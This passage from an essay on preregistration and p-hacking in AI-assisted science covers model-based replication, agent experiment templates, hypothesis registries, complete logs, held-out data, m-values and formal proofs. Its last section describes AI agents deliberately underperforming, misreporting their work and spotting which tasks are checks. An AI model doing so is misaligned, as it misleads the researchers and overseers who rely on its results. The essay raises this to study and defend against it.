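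This suggests that the diary hacks barely transferred, as the protocol requires. But most of them were too small to be much use to a p-hacker. With 100 pairs, a result must reach about 59% to be significant, and only two of the 44 hacks did. When Thomas and colleagues raised the thresholds, the protocol still blocked most of the hacks that met them, but few did.

The peer reviews show more sign of a shared bias. A successful hack worked on the next model 26% of the time, compared with 12% for all configurations. Four of the six hacks that carried over came from prompts that asked for ten judgements at once, and they involved three consecutive releases from two companies. With one of these prompts, Claude Opus 4.6 labelled 3% of the human reviews as AI-written, and the next model in the sequence, Claude Sonnet 4.6, labelled 13%. If models make the same mistake, perhaps because companies train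 them on similar text, waiting for a new model will not remove the mistake and may make it worse.

A researcher could try to exploit this by registering whichever configuration had the largest effect so far, or the one that had worked most often. The protocol still blocked at least 60% of hacks with either strategy. It blocked at least half when all the models came from one company, though some of those groups were small.

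Filing many plans is a more serious threat. If each plan has a 27% chance of carrying over and their results are independent, five secret plans give a 79% chance of at least one success, and ten give 96%. Thomas and colleagues respond that AsPredicted blocks near-duplicates and OSF eventually makes plans public. But plans can stay private indefinitely on AsPredicted, and a determined researcher could file different versions on several registries.

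Using a newer model without preregistering would not solve the problem either. Four of the six models released after the preregistration could still be hacked with at least one of the 11 configurations, and a researcher who had not preregistered could try many more configurations.

The protocol replaces the measuring instrument but not the data, so if the people in a diary study happened to eat less on the second day, an accurate new model will find the same chance pattern. The protocol would not have helped much with the immigration survey either, because a newer model that ran the same registered statistical code would get the same number. And the next model may not be new to someone with early access to it, such as an employee of the company that makes it.

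### A template for experiments on AI agents

Researchers also experiment on the AI agents themselves, for example to see how the agents negotiate or play economic games. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) argues that such experiments are unusually easy to p-hack. The researcher has as many choices as in a study of people, but each extra run takes seconds and costs pennies.

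Vaccaro tested language models for anchoring, the tendency to let an arbitrary number influence a later estimate. The study had 2,430 versions, one for each combination of nine models, three system prompts, three distances between the arbitrary number and the true answer, three ways of presenting that number, five questions and two rules for outliers.

On the scale Vaccaro used, zero means no anchoring and people typically score between 0.3 and 0.6. The models' scores ranged from below zero to above 1. Someone could therefore report "consistent" anchoring in three of the nine models without mentioning that there are 84 ways to choose three. Some of the spread presumably reflects real differences between models and questions, so it does not measure how wrong a typical study would be. Vaccaro presents it only as an illustration.

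Researchers using Vaccaro's template give the exact version of each model, the full text of every prompt, the settings, and rules for retries and refusals. If they want to show that a result holds across several models, they have to list all the models beforehand and report all of them afterwards. They can still adapt the study if they write the rule for doing so in advance, such as switching to harder questions if the models get more than 90% right in a pilot.

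In the template, she would also report how many prompts and models she tried before registering, and an honest answer would reveal the twenty private tests. Vaccaro accepts that people can lie, but argues that a false statement on the record makes deception riskier.

In 2023, the economist John Horton and his colleagues drew the opposite conclusion from low costs, arguing that preregistration works when experiments are too expensive to repeat but offers little when one costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. They are right that the plan's date proves less in that case, but Vaccaro replies that researchers who can search so cheaply need a constraint even more. Sharing the final code, another common suggestion, would let others rerun the successful version but would not reveal the versions the researcher abandoned.

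Vaccaro overstates the evidence from research on people by citing van den Akker and colleagues to support the claim that preregistered studies report more null results. They found almost the same share of positive results with and without preregistration. The argument for the template therefore rests mainly on how easy the search is, and Vaccaro does not test whether the template changes what researchers report.

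### A public registry of AI hypotheses

*Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar and colleagues, May 2026) proposed that AI systems should have to register every hypothesis in a public, machine-readable repository before they start a simulation or an automated laboratory test. People find registration a chore, but a research system could do it with one automatic request. Developers could use the failed hypotheses to train other systems, which now learn mostly from published successes.

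Their own experiment gives another reason for a shared registry. They asked 12 models from four companies to suggest new hypotheses based on recent papers, and measured how similar the suggestions were. Asking ten models for one idea each, instead of one model for ten ideas, raised the effective number of distinct ideas only from 2.9 to 3.6 in materials science and from 2.6 to 3.1 in biology.

So if twenty laboratories ask their agents what to test, several may get the same false idea, and one of them may find a significant result by chance and publish it as a discovery. The nineteen unpublished walking studies illustrate the same problem, except that the laboratories no longer need to think of the idea independently. A registry would let readers find the other laboratories' tests of the idea.

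Bisht and colleagues think that if registration were automatic, skipping it would have to be deliberate. But an operator could switch it off during a private search and turn it on for the final run. Bisht and colleagues also acknowledge that getting everyone to agree on one repository and use it would be hard. The missing results in the economics registry showed that readers need outcomes as well as a list of hypotheses, so an AI registry should record both automatically.

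### Complete logs

A full record of an agent's work could reveal choices its paper leaves out. Luo and colleagues want journals and conferences to require the logs and code behind every AI-generated manuscript, so that reviewers can compare the reported result with all the others the system obtained.

Auditors can still miss problems that a log records. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) describes a test in which a report gave an error rate of 34% when the true figure was 43%. Only five of nine AI auditors noticed, because the correct number was buried in a notebook's output. In another case, a report left out a warning that the same data was used both to choose and to evaluate a model. All three auditors missed the omission, even though the evidence was in the files.

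Better record-keeping may help. *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a research system that records the sources, code and experiments behind each claim. In the developers' audit, between 3.6% and 16.7% of the system's claims did not match the evidence, depending on the task and the type of evidence. Three other systems did worse in every comparison, though the developers were auditing their own product.

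*Symposium* (Pratt, 2026) proposes a permanent shared record for communities of agents. Agents cannot alter what they have published, so they must publish any corrections separately. They must also state their assumptions and mark which material others may cite as evidence. The software checks only the form of an entry and leaves the community to judge its scientific quality. Agents choose what to publish, so they can leave out their failures. *AI-assisted research needs a decision record, not just a disclosure* (Trattner, 2026) makes a smaller proposal, that researchers keep a short record, while they work, of the choices that AI influenced.

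Even a perfect log covers only one run. The psychologist could start twenty sessions, run one test in each, and submit only the log of the one that worked, which would accurately record a single analysis. To count the other nineteen, a reader would need records from someone with access to every session, such as the company that hosts the model or an institution that controls the data.

### Held-out data

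Whoever controls the data can also hold some of it back. Suppose the psychologist has tested 680 students, and a colleague withholds half of the results. Her agent can search the other half without limit. She then registers one test, and the colleague runs it on the withheld half. If walking has no effect, that test will falsely show a benefit only 2.5% of the time.

Splitting the data lowers her power to detect a one-word benefit from 90% with all 680 students to about 63% with 340. The locked half also protects less against false findings the more she uses it. If the colleague lets her test twenty independent false benefits on it, the chance that at least one passes rises to about 40%.

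*Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* (2026) compared ways to prompt language models and used a version of this method. The researchers fixed their plan on 26 October 2026 and recorded its hash, a short code calculated from the file's contents, which changes if anyone edits the file, before they opened the sealed test data. But they kept the plan in their own repository, so outsiders have to trust them about the date and the seal. An independent registry could confirm the date, and an independent data holder could confirm that nobody saw the test data before the plan was fixed.

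### Where a result falls among possible analyses

Miao and colleagues propose a check that needs no advance plan. They call it the *m*-value, and it measures how unusual a reported result is among the results of other reasonable analyses of the same data:

*m* = 2 × the smaller of (share of analyses with a result at or below the reported one) and (share at or above it)

Unlike a p-value, which is based on how the result of one analysis would vary with different data, an *m*-value is based on how the result would vary across different analyses of the same data. If a reported result were a random draw from the reasonable analyses, *m* would fall below 0.05 about 5% of the time.

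To estimate it for the immigration question, Miao and colleagues ran 60 agents: 20 that favoured immigration, 20 that opposed it and 20 with no stated view. They logged more than 6,000 statistical models and kept the 4,392 that passed quality control and an AI review. The set cost about $100, and anyone can use it to judge any other claim about the same question and data.

They then compared it with 897 models reported by 42 human teams. Of these, 13.5% had an *m*-value below 0.05. One team reported a very strong negative effect, with a test statistic of −12.2 and an *m*-value of 0.03, which means that only about 1.5% of the agents' analyses gave a result at least as negative. Among statistically significant results, 40% of the human teams' and 16.7% of the agents' had an *m*-value below 0.05.

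Miao and colleagues think this is consistent with substantial selective reporting. It could also mean that people and agents analyse data differently, since about a fifth of the human models used a type of method that the agents never tried, and an expert may have good reasons for an unusual choice. When Miao and colleagues rebuilt the set with Codex, it agreed with the original on whether a human result fell below or above 0.05 in 93% of cases. That makes the measure look stable, but two AI systems could share the same limitations.

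The *m*-value would also miss a lot of selection on this question. The middle 95% of the agents' test statistics ran from −5.3 to 2.9, so an agent could report a significant negative result with a statistic of −5 or a significant positive one with 2.5, and neither would look extreme. Readers would learn more from the whole range, which shows that reasonable analyses of these data can support opposite conclusions. An *m*-value also can't detect a sample that is misleading by chance, because most sensible analyses of it will give the same wrong answer.

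Its advantage over preregistration is that it works on old papers, as long as the data are available. A preregistration can help only if somebody filed it at the time of the study.

### Why a proof needs no later check

In February 2026, mathematicians ran a challenge called First Proof. They set 10 research problems and kept them unpublished, so that no model could have seen them in training. According to Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), the company's system Aletheia solved six in the week allowed, the best result of any entrant.

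Most research leaves out the denominator, which here is 10. In mathematics, the denominator helps people judge how capable the system is, but it doesn't affect whether a particular proof is correct. An agent can write its proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a computer can then check every step. If the proof passes, the theorem follows from its assumptions, however many attempts failed first. Readers only have to check that the formal statement matches the one in the paper. Proofs written only in ordinary language still need careful reviewers.

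Suppose an agent tests 4,000 hypotheses and reports 350 significant results. With 80% power and a 5% false-positive rate, that count implies that about 200 of the hypotheses are true. The tests would detect 160 of them and produce 190 false positives, so more than half of the findings would be wrong. Someone who saw only the 350 significant results could not calculate this proportion.

Separating true findings from false ones takes new data, which no proof checker can supply. Google DeepMind points out that agents can produce ideas quickly, but laboratory cells still need time to grow. Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, adds that each biomedical test is slow, expensive and only partly informative.

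A list of predictions can at least show, before those tests begin, how many predictions were made. Google DeepMind describes a case in which an AI system picked three existing drugs that might treat liver scarring, and a Stanford researcher picked two. In tests on human liver cells, two of the system's choices worked and neither of the researcher's did. Five drugs are far too few to rank the system against the researcher, but readers can see the misses as well as the hits.

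### Which conditions carry over

A plan is most useful if readers can trust its date, see every other attempt, and know that the claimant had not seen the data. Someone must also compare the plan with the result, and the claimant must lose something if they do not match.

Getting a trusted date for AI outputs is easy, since OSF can date an agent's plan as reliably as a person's. Keeping a registry complete is much harder, because anyone who can run a model privately can leave out the failures, and none of these proposals prevents that.

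Whether the data are unseen depends on the field. A plan for analysing next month's share prices is as credible from an AI agent as from a person, since neither can have tested it on the data. For an old survey, readers need held-out data. Experiments on people still require new participants, and AI does not make these experiments much faster.

AI could improve on how humans compare plans with results, because journals often skip that step. Maier describes a journal run by agents that handled 1,408 reviews for $52.65, less than four cents each. The quality of the reviews depended on whether the reviewer could use the code. Agents that read only the text caught the flaw in 11 of 16 broken drafts, but raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions, which disclosed the limitation. When another agent turned 276 criticisms into scripts and ran them on the data, 77 of the 156 major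 criticisms overturned the paper's main conclusion. An automated check of preregistrations should therefore run the registered analysis as well as read the plan.

The last condition is that departing from the plan has a consequence. An AI agent has no career to lose, so any penalty has to fall on the person or company that submits its work. A journal could refuse papers that do not match their plans, as it can with registered reports. In 2025, Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams noted that AI research venues did not even require preregistration. A major AI conference had held workshops on preregistration in 2020 and 2021, but these attracted few papers compared with the main conference.

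### Poor work that follows the plan

Even if all five conditions hold, a plan may not reveal that an agent did the work badly. Maier reports that some of the 936 agents in the experiment mistook technical faults for findings. At one point they plotted thousands of rate-limit errors, which mean that requests arrived too quickly and were refused, as a "collapse" of self-improvement. Agents could also do poor work deliberately. Pratt warns that advanced models can pursue goals that nobody gave them and misreport what they did.

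An agent could register a test of a new way to train language models, implement the method poorly, and report truthfully that it did not work. The paper would match the plan, and the null result might look like a sign of honesty.

Researchers could borrow the outcome-neutral checks used in registered reports. They would give an agent some tasks they already know it can do, and discard its null results if it fails those tasks. If an agent does poor work deliberately, this helps only when it cannot tell which tasks are the checks.
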